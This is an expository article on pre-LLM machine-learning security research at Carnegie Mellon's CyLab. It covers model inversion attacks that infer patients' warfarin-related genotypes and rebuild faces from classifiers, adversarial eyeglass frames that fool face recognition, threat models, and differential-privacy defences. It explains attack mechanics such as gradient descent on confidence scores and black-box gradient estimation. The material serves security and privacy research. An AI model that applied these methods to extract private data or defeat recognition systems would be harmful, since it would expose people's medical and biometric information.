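# Security research on machine learning at Carnegie Mellon's CyLab before language models: model inversion, eyeglass attacks on face recognition, and their influence

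## The Carnegie Mellon researchers and the idea of a threat model

Between 2014 and about 2021, computer-security researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, with co-authors elsewhere, studied machine-learning models as systems that someone would try to attack. A machine-learning model is a program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. The two best-known results from this period are model inversion and a set of printed eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition program give the wearer somebody else's name. In model inversion, an attacker uses a finished model to infer private information connected with its examples, such as a patient's genetic marker or what a person's face looks like. The researchers published both results at computer-security conferences, where people normally write a description of the attacker, called a threat model, before asking whether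 a system is safe.

### CyLab and the people

CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, opened in 2003 with a $6.1 million grant from the Army Research Office (Lorenzo, *Celebrating 15 Years of CyLab*, 2019). According to the university's launch announcement, *CyLab Aims to Ensure Safety, Privacy for All Computer Users* (2003), it had more than 50 researchers and 80 students. They came from three of the university's schools and its CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded office that had received more than 114,000 reports of viruses and break-ins in the first nine months of that year.

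Much of the machine learning research associated with CyLab had authors elsewhere. Matt Fredrikson did the first model inversion study at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, before he came to Carnegie Mellon. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues used a model that predicts doses of the blood-thinning drug warfarin to infer patients' genetic markers. Four of his five co-authors were also at Wisconsin, and the fifth was at the Marshfield Clinic Research Foundation. By 2015 Fredrikson had moved to Carnegie Mellon, and he wrote the better-known sequel, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, with Somesh Jha, still at Wisconsin, and Thomas Ristenpart, by then at Cornell Tech. They rebuilt recognisable faces from face-recognition models.

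The eyeglass work is more closely tied to Carnegie Mellon. Three of the 2016 paper's four authors were there: Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer. The fourth, Michael Reiter, was at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, but according to UNC's staff biography, *Michael K. Reiter*, he had joined Carnegie Mellon in 2001, served as CyLab's founding technical director and left for North Carolina in 2007. Bauer and Sharif, then his doctoral student, both belonged to CyLab.

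The two lines of work were connected early. The acknowledgements in Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues' *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) thank Fredrikson for discussions about adversarial machine learning, and the paper classifies attackers by what they know, using a scheme from an article that Fredrikson co-wrote with Nicolas Papernot and others. The two groups later shared a project on fooling image classifiers and malware detectors and on the leakage of training data from models. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #16*, a bulletin from an online hub for security research, lists Bauer as the project's leader and Fredrikson as co-leader, with North Carolina researchers taking part. Fredrikson went on to co-write attacks on aligned language models, which are trained to follow their developer's rules and refuse harmful requests.

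### A door lock as the example

Suppose a laboratory with ten staff installs a camera and a face-recognition program at the door of its store room. The program identifies whoever stands there and logs the name. The door opens only for Ana. Ben, a colleague the program can also recognize, wants to get in.

The program is a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one answer from a fixed set, here one of ten names. The numbers are the brightness values of the photograph. Sharif's team used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The training data are the labelled photographs from which the program learned. Sharif and colleagues needed only about 40 per person because they reused most of a network that other researchers had trained on about 2.6 million pictures of celebrities.

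Such a classifier usually works in two steps, as Fredrikson and colleagues describe. It first computes a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, for each possible answer, and then picks the answer with the highest score. A clear photograph of Ana might give 0.95 for Ana and spread the remaining 0.05 over the other nine. People often read the scores as probabilities, though they are not guaranteed to be. Face++, a commercial face-recognition service on which Sharif's team tested an attack, did not explain precisely to its users what its scores meant. Many services of this kind return the scores along with the name.

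Because the lock shows its scores, Ben can see Ana's score rise from 0.02 to 0.03 and know which changes to his photograph bring it closer to passing. If the lock showed only "not Ana", he couldn't tell that a photograph had come slightly closer.

Ben can follow the hint systematically using gradient descent. He first chooses an error to reduce. The simplest choice is one minus Ana's score, so the error starts at 0.98. For each value in the photograph, he calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, g. He then moves every value a small step against its slope, so the photograph x becomes x − αg, where α sets the step size, and repeats this until the error stops falling. He leaves the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its answers, unchanged. The engineers who trained the lock used the same method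 to adjust those parameters while holding the photographs fixed. Gradient descent is certain to find the best possible answer only when the error has a simple bowl-like shape, which a neural network's error generally lacks, but in practice it often finds a good enough one.

Both of the famous attacks use this descent, but they start from different images and change different pixels. Fredrikson's team began with a blank image and adjusted all its pixels until the model gave a high score to a chosen name. The resulting picture could resemble that person, which breached their privacy. Sharif's team began with photographs of the attacker and changed only the pixels of the eyeglass frames, about 6.5% of the image, to produce a disguise that revealed no one's private information.

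The disguise is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), that very small alterations suffice. They looked for the change r to an image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

|f(x + r) − h| + κ|r|

Here f(x + r) is the list of scores for the altered image, and h is the list the attacker wants, with 1 for the target and 0 for everyone else. The first term shrinks as the model's scores approach h. The second term is the size of the change, and the constant κ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small. Bauer's lecture slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, show the effect on a network that had correctly labelled a lion, a racing car and a traffic light. After barely visible changes to the images, the network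 labelled them a pelican (score 0.85), a speedboat (0.92) and jeans (0.89).

Researchers still disagreed in 2016 about why this happens. Szegedy's team conjectured that such images are rare cases that a finite training set will always miss. A later explanation is that many tiny changes add up, because each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If a unit adds 10,000 inputs with weights of plus or minus one, shifting each input by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by 100.

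To calculate the gradient exactly, Ben needs white-box access, which means he can read the model's structure and parameters. With black-box access, he can only send inputs and see outputs, though he may choose each input based on earlier answers. The kind of access an attacker gets can be a business decision. BigML, a service that hosted trained models, left it to each model's owner. A black-box attacker who sees scores can still estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time slightly, which takes roughly two queries per value. One step on the lock's photograph would take about 300,000 queries, far too many to make at a door, so practical black-box attacks need searches that use fewer. The white-box assumption gives the attacker less of an advantage than it seems to, since earlier work had found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

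### What a threat model states

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and the test of success. Ben's goal could be impersonation (being recognised as Ana), dodging (being recognised as anyone but himself, so that the log is wrong), or inversion (recovering Ana's face from the model). His knowledge of the model is white-box or black-box, and he may also have other material, such as photographs of himself to practise on. His capability is what he can alter. He can put on glasses, but he cannot change the lighting or edit the image after the camera has taken it. The test of success might be that the door opens within three attempts and a guard watching the camera feed notices nothing odd.

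Each entry also excludes some attacks. Sharif and colleagues assume an attacker who arrives after training and so cannot add mislabelled pictures to the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues leave out dishonest service providers and anyone who breaks into the server through an ordinary software bug. Neither group doubted that these dangers were real, but security people already knew about them. A lock that withstood Ben's glasses could still be vulnerable to these other attacks.

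The test of success is the easiest part of a threat model to neglect, and Bauer gives a good example of why it matters. Suppose a pair of glasses makes the program misread 90% of video frames. This is complete success against a laptop that unlocks by face, because the attacker needs only one good frame. Bauer puts the success at zero for a protester who wants to stay anonymous in front of surveillance cameras, because one correctly read frame is enough to identify her. He offers this as speculation, but rough arithmetic supports him. If frames were independent, a 90% rate would get someone through 100 frames, a few seconds of video, about once in 38,000 tries. Real frames are not independent, so her true chance is surely higher, though hardly high enough to rely on.

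Writing the test down also creates work for researchers. The eyeglass paper required the attack to be inconspicuous, so that people who saw it would not notice an attack. The researchers conceded that only studies with human subjects could measure this properly, and they had not done one. The same four people published a sequel, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, in 2019. The slides describe the later experiments, in which people judged whether frames were real and the team varied head angle and lighting.

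### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Engineers normally test a face-recognition program on photographs it has not seen before and report the percentage it gets right. The network that Sharif's team built on had scored 98.95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of faces photographed in uncontrolled conditions. The only impostors in such tests are what the biometrics field calls zero-effort impostors, who do not try to fool the system.

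The assumption shows in how an operator sets the threshold, the score an answer must exceed for the lock to accept it. For the ten-person network in the eyeglass study, a threshold of 0.85 kept out every zero-effort impostor in the test data and still accepted 92.31% of genuine attempts. A second network, trained to recognize 143 people, was harder to tune. At 0.90 it accepted 92.01% of genuine attempts and 0.4% of impostors. Rejecting every impostor cut genuine acceptances to 41.42%, which would make the lock useless.

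These figures are a sensible measure of how often the wrong person gets in without trying to fool the system, but Ben is trying to fool it. Accuracy is an average over whatever photographs somebody collected, whereas he needs only one image that works, and he can use gradient descent to look for it. When the researchers put on their printed frames, some of them got past those same thresholds and some did not. A successful attack does not, however, show how many people will ever try one.

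### Where the approach came from

Spam filters and intrusion detectors faced adaptive opponents long before face recognition did. Fredrikson and colleagues cite two papers from that period. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek's *Adversarial learning* (2005) considered an attacker without a complete description of the classifier, which is close to what later writers call black-box access. Marco Barreno and colleagues' *Can machine learning be secure?* (2006) considered both inputs that a classifier wrongly passes as normal and inputs that cause enough false alarms to overwhelm the administrator. Fredrikson and colleagues distinguish their 2015 paper from this work because their attacker wants to obtain private information, not to evade a filter, but they suggest that the same mechanisms might serve both purposes.

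The eyeglass paper cites neither work, so it is hard to show that they influenced it directly. Its security references are attacks on particular filters, including a 2004 attack on statistical spam filters and a 2016 attack on Google's phishing-page filter. The paper mostly contrasts these attacks with its own, since a spammer controls every character the filter receives but a person in front of a camera controls only her appearance. The mathematics came from Szegedy's group, whose attacker edits pixels directly. Bauer shows his audience images made in that way, asks whether this is an attack at all, and answers that it may mean little until someone has specified the context.

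The labels white-box and black-box can be ambiguous even when the context is fixed. In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues gave their attacker black-box access. The 2015 paper describes the same attacker as white-box but the algorithm as black-box. Both descriptions are defensible. Medical researchers often publish dosing models in full, so the attacker may well have the whole formula, but the attack only requires running it and reading the dose.

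| Year | Study | Kind of evidence | Attacker's knowledge | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Fredrikson and colleagues, warfarin dosing | Case study on patient records, with simulated clinical trials | Black-box, plus the patient's dose and background | Correct guesses of a genetic marker; simulated harm to patients when dosing models include privacy protection |
| 2015 | Fredrikson and colleagues, survey models | Laboratory experiment on models from a public marketplace | Black-box and white-box compared | Correct guesses of intimate survey answers |
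| 2015 | Fredrikson and colleagues, face models | Laboratory experiment with human judges | White-box; black-box for the simplest model | How often people matched a rebuilt face to the right person |
| 2016 | Sharif and colleagues, eyeglass frames | Digital simulations, then physical trials with three wearers | White-box | Share of images that the program gave the wrong name, or the target's name |
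| 2016 | Sharif and colleagues, Face++ | Test on a commercial service, with digital images only | Black-box | Successful impersonations and the number of queries they took |
| 2019 | Eyeglass sequel, as Bauer presents it | Physical trials and human judgements | White-box | How often people took the frames for real ones; success by head angle and lighting |

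## A case study with patient records: inferring genes from a drug dose

Warfarin, the blood thinner in the 2014 study, is hard to dose. One patient may need ten times as much as another. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors have usually started everyone on the same amount and adjusted it over weeks or months of clinic visits until the patient's blood clotted at the right speed. The resulting amount is called the stable dose.

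Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in the dose people need, according to research that Fredrikson and colleagues cite. By early 2013, more than 50 papers had looked for formulas that predict the dose from a patient's genes and medical background. The formulas are published, but the patient records behind them often stay private. Fredrikson's team asked whether the formula alone could reveal a patient's genes, and their paper won a Best Paper award at the USENIX Security conference.

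### The records and the attacker

The records came from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, which gathered them at 21 sites in nine countries. Each record lists a patient's stable warfarin dose, genetic variants, and facts such as age, height, weight, race and other medicines. The consortium had already made the data public without names, so the team used it as a stand-in for the many similar collections that hospitals cannot release. After removing patients with missing genetic results, the team derived a dosing formula from 2,644 patients and set aside another 853 for validation.

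The formula is a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The consortium had found that more complicated methods did no better. In the consortium's version, the sum is the square root of the dose. According to weights that Fredrikson and colleagues showed in their conference talk, two copies of the A variant of VKORC1, written A/A, lower the sum by about 1.70. If a patient's other characteristics add up to 6, the dose is 36 without those copies and about 18.5 with them. A difference that large makes the formula useful to a doctor, and it also helps someone who knows the dose infer the gene.

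The attacker wants to know which variants of one of the two genes a particular patient has. He has black-box access to the formula and knows the patient's stable dose, which is itself medical information that he would have to obtain, perhaps from a pill bottle. The team tried giving him either basic demographics (age group, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the two genes. He also knows how common each value is among patients, which studies usually publish, and how large the formula's errors tend to be. His success is measured by how much more often he guesses right than someone who always names the most common variant.

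In *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models*, Mehnaz, Li and Bertino (2020) call this kind of model inversion "attribute inference" and distinguish it from reconstruction, in which the attacker builds a typical input, such as a face, for a given name.

### Running the formula forward to guess backward

The attacker can't simply run the formula in reverse, because many different patients would get the same dose. He tries each possible genotype instead. For each one he runs the formula forward and checks how well the predicted dose fits the dose the patient really takes. He multiplies the fit by how common the genotype is and picks the genotype with the largest product. If he is missing other facts about the patient, he repeats this for every combination of the missing values and adds up the products. In symbols, the weight of a genotype v is

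W(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p₁(x₁) × … × p_d(x_d)

where the sum runs over every possible record x that has genotype v and agrees with what the attacker knows. Here f(x) is the dose the formula predicts for that record, and y is the patient's stable dose. The factor π(y, f(x)) is the probability that someone with that prediction really needs y, and each p is the frequency of one value in the population.

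The numbers in this example are invented. Ben, the colleague from the laboratory, learns that Ana takes 28 milligrams of warfarin a week. He also knows every fact about her that the formula uses except her VKORC1 genotype. The formula's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 milligrams, so Ben scores the dose it predicts for each possible genotype by e^(−d²/128), where d is the predicted dose's distance from 28 milligrams.

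| Genotype (invented figures) | Frequency | Predicted weekly dose | Fit to 28 mg | Frequency × fit | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.40 | 42 mg | 0.22 | 0.087 | 15% |
| A/G | 0.35 | 33 mg | 0.82 | 0.288 | 51% |
| A/A | 0.25 | 22 mg | 0.75 | 0.189 | 34% |

The formula changes Ben's guess from G/G, the most common genotype, to A/G, and raises his chance of being right from 40% to 51%. But 10% of patients take a second medicine, which cuts the three predicted doses to 30, 24 and 16. If Ben doesn't know whether Ana takes it, he tries each genotype with and without the medicine. The probability of G/G rises to 20%, because Ana's dose fits G/G well if she takes the medicine. The probability of A/G falls to 50%, but it remains his guess.

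Fredrikson's team showed that this method makes the fewest expected mistakes for an attacker with only this information. The attacker knows how common each trait is but not how traits are correlated, so he treats them as independent. Real traits are correlated. In the United States, roughly 86% of people of African descent have the G/G genotype, against roughly 40% of people of European descent. An attacker who used that link could improve on the method. Even without the formula, he could use it to do better than always guessing the most common genotype, so the study's baseline is rather weak.

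### What the attack achieved

Guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype for every patient is correct 36% of the time, while the attack was correct 58% of the time. To estimate the best an attacker could do with methods of this type, the team also trained a model directly on the patient records to predict the genotype. It was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack.

The attack failed on CYP2C9. Three-quarters of patients share the most common combination, so always guessing it is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model beat that. The team therefore also reported AUCROC, on which blind guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, however unevenly the answers are distributed. On that score both did slightly better than guessing. So the formula revealed one gene of the two. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in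 Practice* (2019) attributes the success of such an attack to the correlation between the hidden attribute and the model's output. A case study of one drug can show that a realistic formula has enough of this correlation to be worth exploiting, but not how many other medical formulas do.

The attacker also did better on patients whose records were used to fit the formula. For VKORC1, his accuracy was 3 percentage points higher on training patients than on validation patients, and his AUCROC was 4 points higher. (The paper's introduction reports the 4-point gap as accuracy.) For CYP2C9, the gaps were 1.5 points in accuracy and 2 in AUCROC. Gaps this small could come from how the patients happened to be divided, so the team repeated the split 100 times. On average, the attacker still did better on training patients, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

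### Differential privacy and the simulated trials

Differential privacy, the remedy the team tested, is a promise about how much one person's record can affect what a researcher releases. Write K for a randomised procedure that turns a set of records into a published formula. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's row, and any set S of possible results,

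Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

A small epsilon gives a strong privacy guarantee. At an epsilon of 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with one version of Ana's row as with another. That limit rises to 2.7 at an epsilon of 1, 148 at 5, and about 485 million at 20, which guarantees almost no privacy.

A procedure provides differential privacy by adding random noise. Fredrikson's team used a published method called the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the error function that linear regression minimises and then finds the weights as usual. They also tried adding noise to a table that counts the patients with each combination of traits. Anyone can use this table to generate artificial records. For each method, they produced 100 private versions at each of five values of epsilon, from 0.25 to 100, and attacked them all.

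With the private formulas, an epsilon of 1 or less effectively stopped the attack. The attacker had no advantage on training patients, and at an epsilon of 1 guessed VKORC1 only 5 points better than the baseline. The advantage on training patients returned at an epsilon of 5 and above, and by 20 the attack worked about as well as on an ordinary formula. The noisy tables protected patients less, giving the attacker some advantage on training patients for VKORC1 at every epsilon, even 0.25, where the privacy guarantee still allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 1.28.

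Noise also makes the doses worse. To measure the effect on patients' health, the team simulated a clinical trial with patients drawn from the 853 validation records. One group started on the standard fixed dose of 10 milligrams a day, another on the dose from the ordinary formula, and a third on the dose from a private formula. For the rest of the 90 simulated days, the team used rules from a real trial to adjust each patient's dose according to how the blood was clotting. They simulated the clotting with a physiological model and took the risk of stroke, bleeding and death at each clotting level from an earlier pooled study.

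At an epsilon of 5 or less, patients on private formulas had a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death than patients on the fixed dose, up to 1.26 times as high. At 20 or more, private formulas seemed to lower the risk of stroke and death, but at those settings they protected almost nobody's genes. None of the five settings gave both privacy and a medical benefit.

The doses were simulated, so the 1.26 depends on the accuracy of the physiological model and the pooled risks behind it. It is also a ratio, so it does not show how many patients would die. Randomised trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improves warfarin dosing, so the benefit that noise destroyed was itself uncertain. Still, the simulation suggested that the noise could harm patients, which a plain error rate would not have shown. This was not obvious beforehand, because doctors correct a poor starting dose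 within days or weeks.

Much of the harm came from the particular way of adding noise. In *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) used the same records and simulation. They first found the formula, with a penalty on large weights that keeps any one patient from shifting the result far, and then added noise to the weights. Their formulas were accurate even at an epsilon of 0.1, and the simulated risks of death, bleeding and stroke were well below those of the functional mechanism.

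The better formulas were also easier to invert. Wu and colleagues proved that this effect is not specific to warfarin. Adding less noise makes a model more accurate, and a more accurate model makes its inputs easier to infer. They left open what this means for privacy, but remarked that somebody who cares only about differential privacy can ignore it. Their result casts some doubt on the 2014 interpretation of the attack. At an epsilon of 0.1, replacing Ana's record with somebody else's would have barely changed the probability of getting the same formula. If Ben can still guess her genotype from the formula, her participation contributed very little to his guess.

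### The objection that inference is not a breach

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to counting such guesses as leaks. In his June 2016 blog post "Statistical inference considered harmful", he argued that learning a fact about a population and applying it to one person is science. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a university course's reading list, includes the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning.

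In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), a reply to a paper about census data, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues give the argument in full. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that a Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a raised risk. The researchers established the link before Mr. S was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. To think otherwise, Bun and colleagues write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

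The warfarin case fits this pattern. VKORC1 affects the dose through its role in recycling vitamin K, and researchers would find the link in any large group of patients. Once they publish it, Ben can guess the genotype of any warfarin patient whose dose he knows, including people who have never been in a study. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) mocks as "spooky action at a distance" the idea that training a model on some people would breach the privacy of strangers.

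The 2014 results allow a direct test of the objection, because the 853 validation patients had no influence on the formula. The attack beat the baseline by 22 percentage points on training patients and by about 19 on validation patients, so only about 3 points depended on having been in the training data. The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype of about 580 more training patients than the baseline did, but only about 80 of these additional identifications depended on the patients' own records being in the data.

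Francis and Wagner (2024) argue in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* that a dataset cannot compromise the privacy of someone who is not in it, so the success rate on outsiders is the fair baseline. They call the remaining 3% above that baseline negligible and say that the attack is not a vulnerability, much less a risk. In the lecture slides *Privacy in the Year 2027*, Shmatikov likewise measures a breach as the gap between what a model allows someone to infer about a person in its training data and about an arbitrary member of the population.

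That verdict seems right for the average patient. The gap is real, since it persisted across 100 divisions of the data, but an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. The gap may still be larger for some patients than for others. In a linear regression, a patient with an unusual combination of traits shifts the weights toward fitting her own record more than a typical patient does, and the study does not report whether a few such patients account for most of the 3 points. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) later studied how overfitting and the influence of single attributes cause leakage, using both formal proofs and experiments.

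The objection is also less useful to the patient. Suppose Ana told Ben her dose when it seemed harmless, before anyone had published the formula. After publication, Ben could use the dose as a clue about her genes. Differential privacy compares what happens when researchers use her record with what happens when they don't. The formula exists in both cases, so the comparison doesn't capture the effect of publishing it. Cormode's *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) had already warned that releasing even anonymised data may reveal unknown facts about a population that compromise individuals. Cormode also doubted that "attack", a word privacy researchers took from security, was the right term, since the guesser cannot tell which of his guesses are true.

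The statistician Tore Dalenius had set a stricter goal in 1977. He held that a release discloses something whenever it lets anyone determine a private value more accurately than they could without it. The warfarin formula fails that standard badly. Cynthia Dwork showed that any useful medical finding fails it too when she proposed differential privacy as an attainable substitute. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) accepts that inversion may be impossible to prevent when a model rests on statistical facts about the population. Fredrikson's team knew that differential privacy does not aim to protect attributes, but they tested it because other researchers had proposed it for that purpose, for example to hide patients' diseases. They suggested restricting access to a model when no amount of noise strikes a tolerable balance.

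The disagreement is mostly about what a privacy guarantee should cover. The 2014 attack found a leak of about 3 points if the guarantee should cover taking part in a study, and 22 points if it should cover what strangers can work out about a person. Researchers can't remove most of the larger leak by changing how they train the formula without also making the doses worse.

### Later tests of attribute inference

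Anyone who wants to claim the larger figure still has to show that the attacker needs the model. If 80% of people share an answer, always guessing that answer is right 80% of the time without any model. Mehnaz and colleagues therefore used scores that give such guessing no credit, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for anyone who gives the same answer every time. They trained decision trees and neural networks on census-type data and on survey data similar to that behind the 2015 attacks on survey models. Their new black-box attacks beat Fredrikson's earlier one. Some groups, such as people of a particular gender or race, were easier to attack than others, so averages alone can be misleading.

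Their comparison guessers knew only how common each answer was, but a colleague like Ben knows much more. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) used a better-informed comparison, imputation. This ordinary statistical practice fills a gap in a record from its other entries, using patterns found in complete records, and needs no access to the model. On two large datasets, imputation outperformed three existing black-box attacks, and a fourth, stronger attack did only about as well. On these measures, black-box access to the model added no significant privacy risk.

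The 2014 study contains something close to this comparison. Its researchers also trained a model directly on the consortium's patient records, and that model beat the attack by about 5 points without using the dosing formula. But most people who might want to know a colleague's genotype do not have thousands of patient records. The published formula does help them, because its few weights summarize the relationship between dose and genes in those records. Later work, including *a methodology for modeling model inversion attacks*, tried to measure formally how much access to a model adds to what an attacker already knows.

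Ben could also try membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. He would write out Ana's record three times, once with each genotype, and test which version the model had trained on. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that this is unlikely to work, even on models that reveal membership, because the tests can tell a training record from a very different one but not from a near copy that differs in a single entry. The experiments covered five membership attacks and three attribute attacks on three public datasets. An attacker could still get close to the true value, which would help more with an income than with a genotype.

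These negative results all concern either the exact recovery of one attribute or attackers who see only a model's answers. After the imputation results, the researchers turned to white-box attacks, hoping to extract more from a model's parameters. For the warfarin formula, seeing the answers is nearly equivalent to seeing the parameters, because anyone who can run a linear formula can work out all its weights with one query for each input and one more for the constant. A neural network that recognises faces has far more parameters, and the difference between the two kinds of access matters a great deal.

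## Laboratory experiments that rebuild faces from a trained model

Ben could guess Ana's genotype by trying all three possibilities, but he can't guess her face that way. The photographs in the 2015 study by Fredrikson and colleagues had 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Even if every pixel were pure black or pure white, there would be 2^10,304 possible pictures, a number with 3,102 digits. The paper's other experiments, on models of survey answers, had only a few values to try. For faces, the team needed a method that didn't require trying every possible picture.

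### From a name to a picture

The attacker knows a name that the model can return and wants a picture of that person. Fredrikson's team searched for it by gradient descent, as in the door-lock example. Ben reduces the error c(x) = 1 − f_Ana(x), where f_Ana(x) is Ana's confidence score for the picture x. He starts with a blank picture and repeats the step

xᵢ = P(xᵢ₋₁ − λ∇c(xᵢ₋₁))

Here ∇c is the gradient, λ is the step size (0.1 in the experiments), and P is an optional clean-up of the picture. Ben stops after 5,000 steps, or earlier if 100 steps bring no improvement or the error falls below a threshold, and keeps the picture with the lowest error. The paper gives the threshold as 0.99, which taken literally would end the search at a score of 0.01, so the team probably meant a score of 0.99. If Ben has a blurred photograph of somebody, he can add a term to the error that uses it, and the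 search then deblurs the photograph.

It is not obvious that a high score should produce anything like a face. The simplest model in the study, softmax regression, makes the reason fairly clear. It gives each person k a list of weights w_k, one weight per pixel, and adds up the weighted pixels to get a total s_k. Ana's score is e^(s_Ana) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over everyone. The slope of her score with respect to the picture is then

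f_Ana × (w_Ana − Σ f_j w_j)

so each step adds some of Ana's weights to the picture and subtracts an average of everybody's. Training raises Ana's weight on a pixel that is bright in her photographs and dark in other people's. The attack brightens the same pixel, and the picture comes to show what sets her apart from the others. A network with hidden layers first combines the pixels in complicated ways, so its weights no longer line up with the parts of a face.

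### Forty people and three models

The photographs came from AT&T Laboratories Cambridge, which had taken ten black-and-white pictures of each of 40 people, with varied lighting and expressions and with or without glasses. The team trained each model on seven pictures per person and kept three for validation.

| Model | Hidden layers | Error rate | Average time to rebuild a face | Average steps |
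|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 |
| One-hidden-layer network | 3,000 units | 4.2% | 21.6 minutes | 3,096 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 11.5 minutes | 4,729 |

The error rates look further apart than they are. With 120 validation photographs, they correspond to nine, five and four mistakes.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress a picture into a shorter code and restore it. Because a white-box attacker can separate the layers, the team searched the codes of the first layer instead of the pixels. At every step they turned the code back into a picture, removed noise, sharpened it and compressed it again. Without this clean-up, the rebuilt faces were much noisier.

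### The line-up test

To test whether people could recognise the rebuilt faces, the team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a rebuilt face beside five photographs and had to pick the same person or answer that the person was not there. The right person was there 80% of the time. The model had not trained on that person's photograph, so workers had to recognise the person rather than match a picture. In a tenth of the tasks, the team replaced the rebuilt face with an ordinary photograph to check how well people could do the task. Workers earned 8 cents per answer and 5 more if it was right.

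For softmax regression, 75% of answers were right, and workers found the target up to 87% of the time when it was in the line-up. (The paper's introduction puts the overall figure above 80%.) Random guessing among the six answers would be right 17% of the time. Workers did worse with the other two models, though still at least twice as well as guessing. The one-hidden-layer network gave only a faint outline of a face, and the autoencoder gave a blur. So the more accurate models were harder to invert, at least with this method.

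The paper also reports accuracy close to 95% for softmax regression among skilled workers. That figure is probably inflated, because the team selected these workers partly on the result it then measured. They counted as skilled only if they had completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. If every worker had a 75% chance of being right and did five tasks, those with four or five right answers would average about 87% without being any more skilled than the rest. The line-up was also fairly easy, since the team chose the other faces at random, and a beard or a pair of glasses could rule out several of them. A police line-up of similar-looking people would be harder.

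### Rounding the scores

A black-box attacker needs two queries per pixel, or about 20,600 queries, to estimate the gradient for each step. Against softmax regression, the attack still took only about a minute per face, and the pictures looked identical to the white-box ones. Against the other two models, at roughly 70 milliseconds per query, it would have taken 50 to 80 days per face.

The estimate depends on very small changes in the score, so Fredrikson's team tried hiding them. They rounded the softmax model's scores to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and reran the black-box attack for each. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no picture at all. It probably failed at 0.1 because it starts from a blank picture. With 40 people to choose from, the target's score for that picture would be near 0.025, which rounds to zero. Scores for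 very similar pictures also round to zero, so the attacker can't tell which changes would raise the score.

Rounding confidence scores makes little difference to an honest user. The face-recognition systems in the eyeglass study used thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90, which still work when scores are rounded to the nearest 0.05. In the abstract of the model-inversion paper, the researchers conclude that these attacks can be avoided with "negligible degradation to utility". But they had tried one attack on their simplest model, and they warned that they had not tested attacks adapted to the defence. An attacker might start from a photograph that already scores well, or change many pixels at once so that the score moves further. The researchers saw no obvious way to stop a white-box attacker, who can compute the unrounded scores himself.

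Mostafa Kahla and colleagues later inverted models that return only a name, without scores, as *Robust Privacy* (2026) recounts. They made small changes to a picture, watched when the name changed, and used that to estimate how to adjust the picture further. Rounding is also weak against membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* reports that on shopping records the attack was right 92% of the time without a defence and 89% with the coarser rounding tested. When the model returned only a label, the attack was still right 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

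### An average face or a training photograph

The same paper makes the main objection to calling the 2015 result a leak of training data. The attack builds an input that scores near 1 for one class and near 0 for the rest. According to the paper, this input is an average of the features that characterise the class, not a picture from the training set. It looks like Ana only because a face-recognition model has one class per person, and an average of Ana's photographs still looks like Ana.

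In softmax regression, if training starts with weights near zero, Ana's weights end up close to a weighted sum of the training photographs, with hers counted positively and other people's negatively. The attack copies those weights into the picture.

To show what happens when a class is more varied, the researchers inverted a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The results did not depict any recognisable object, and the researchers concluded that inversion gives meaningless results when the members of a class differ. However, the network was also much deeper than softmax regression, and later work on faces found that depth alone is enough to make the 2015 method fail.

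Whether an average face counts as a breach depends on the threat model. Fredrikson and colleagues had counted an attack as successful if the attacker could pick the victim out of a set of faces. An average face meets that test, but it does not help an attacker determine whether a particular photograph was in the training data.

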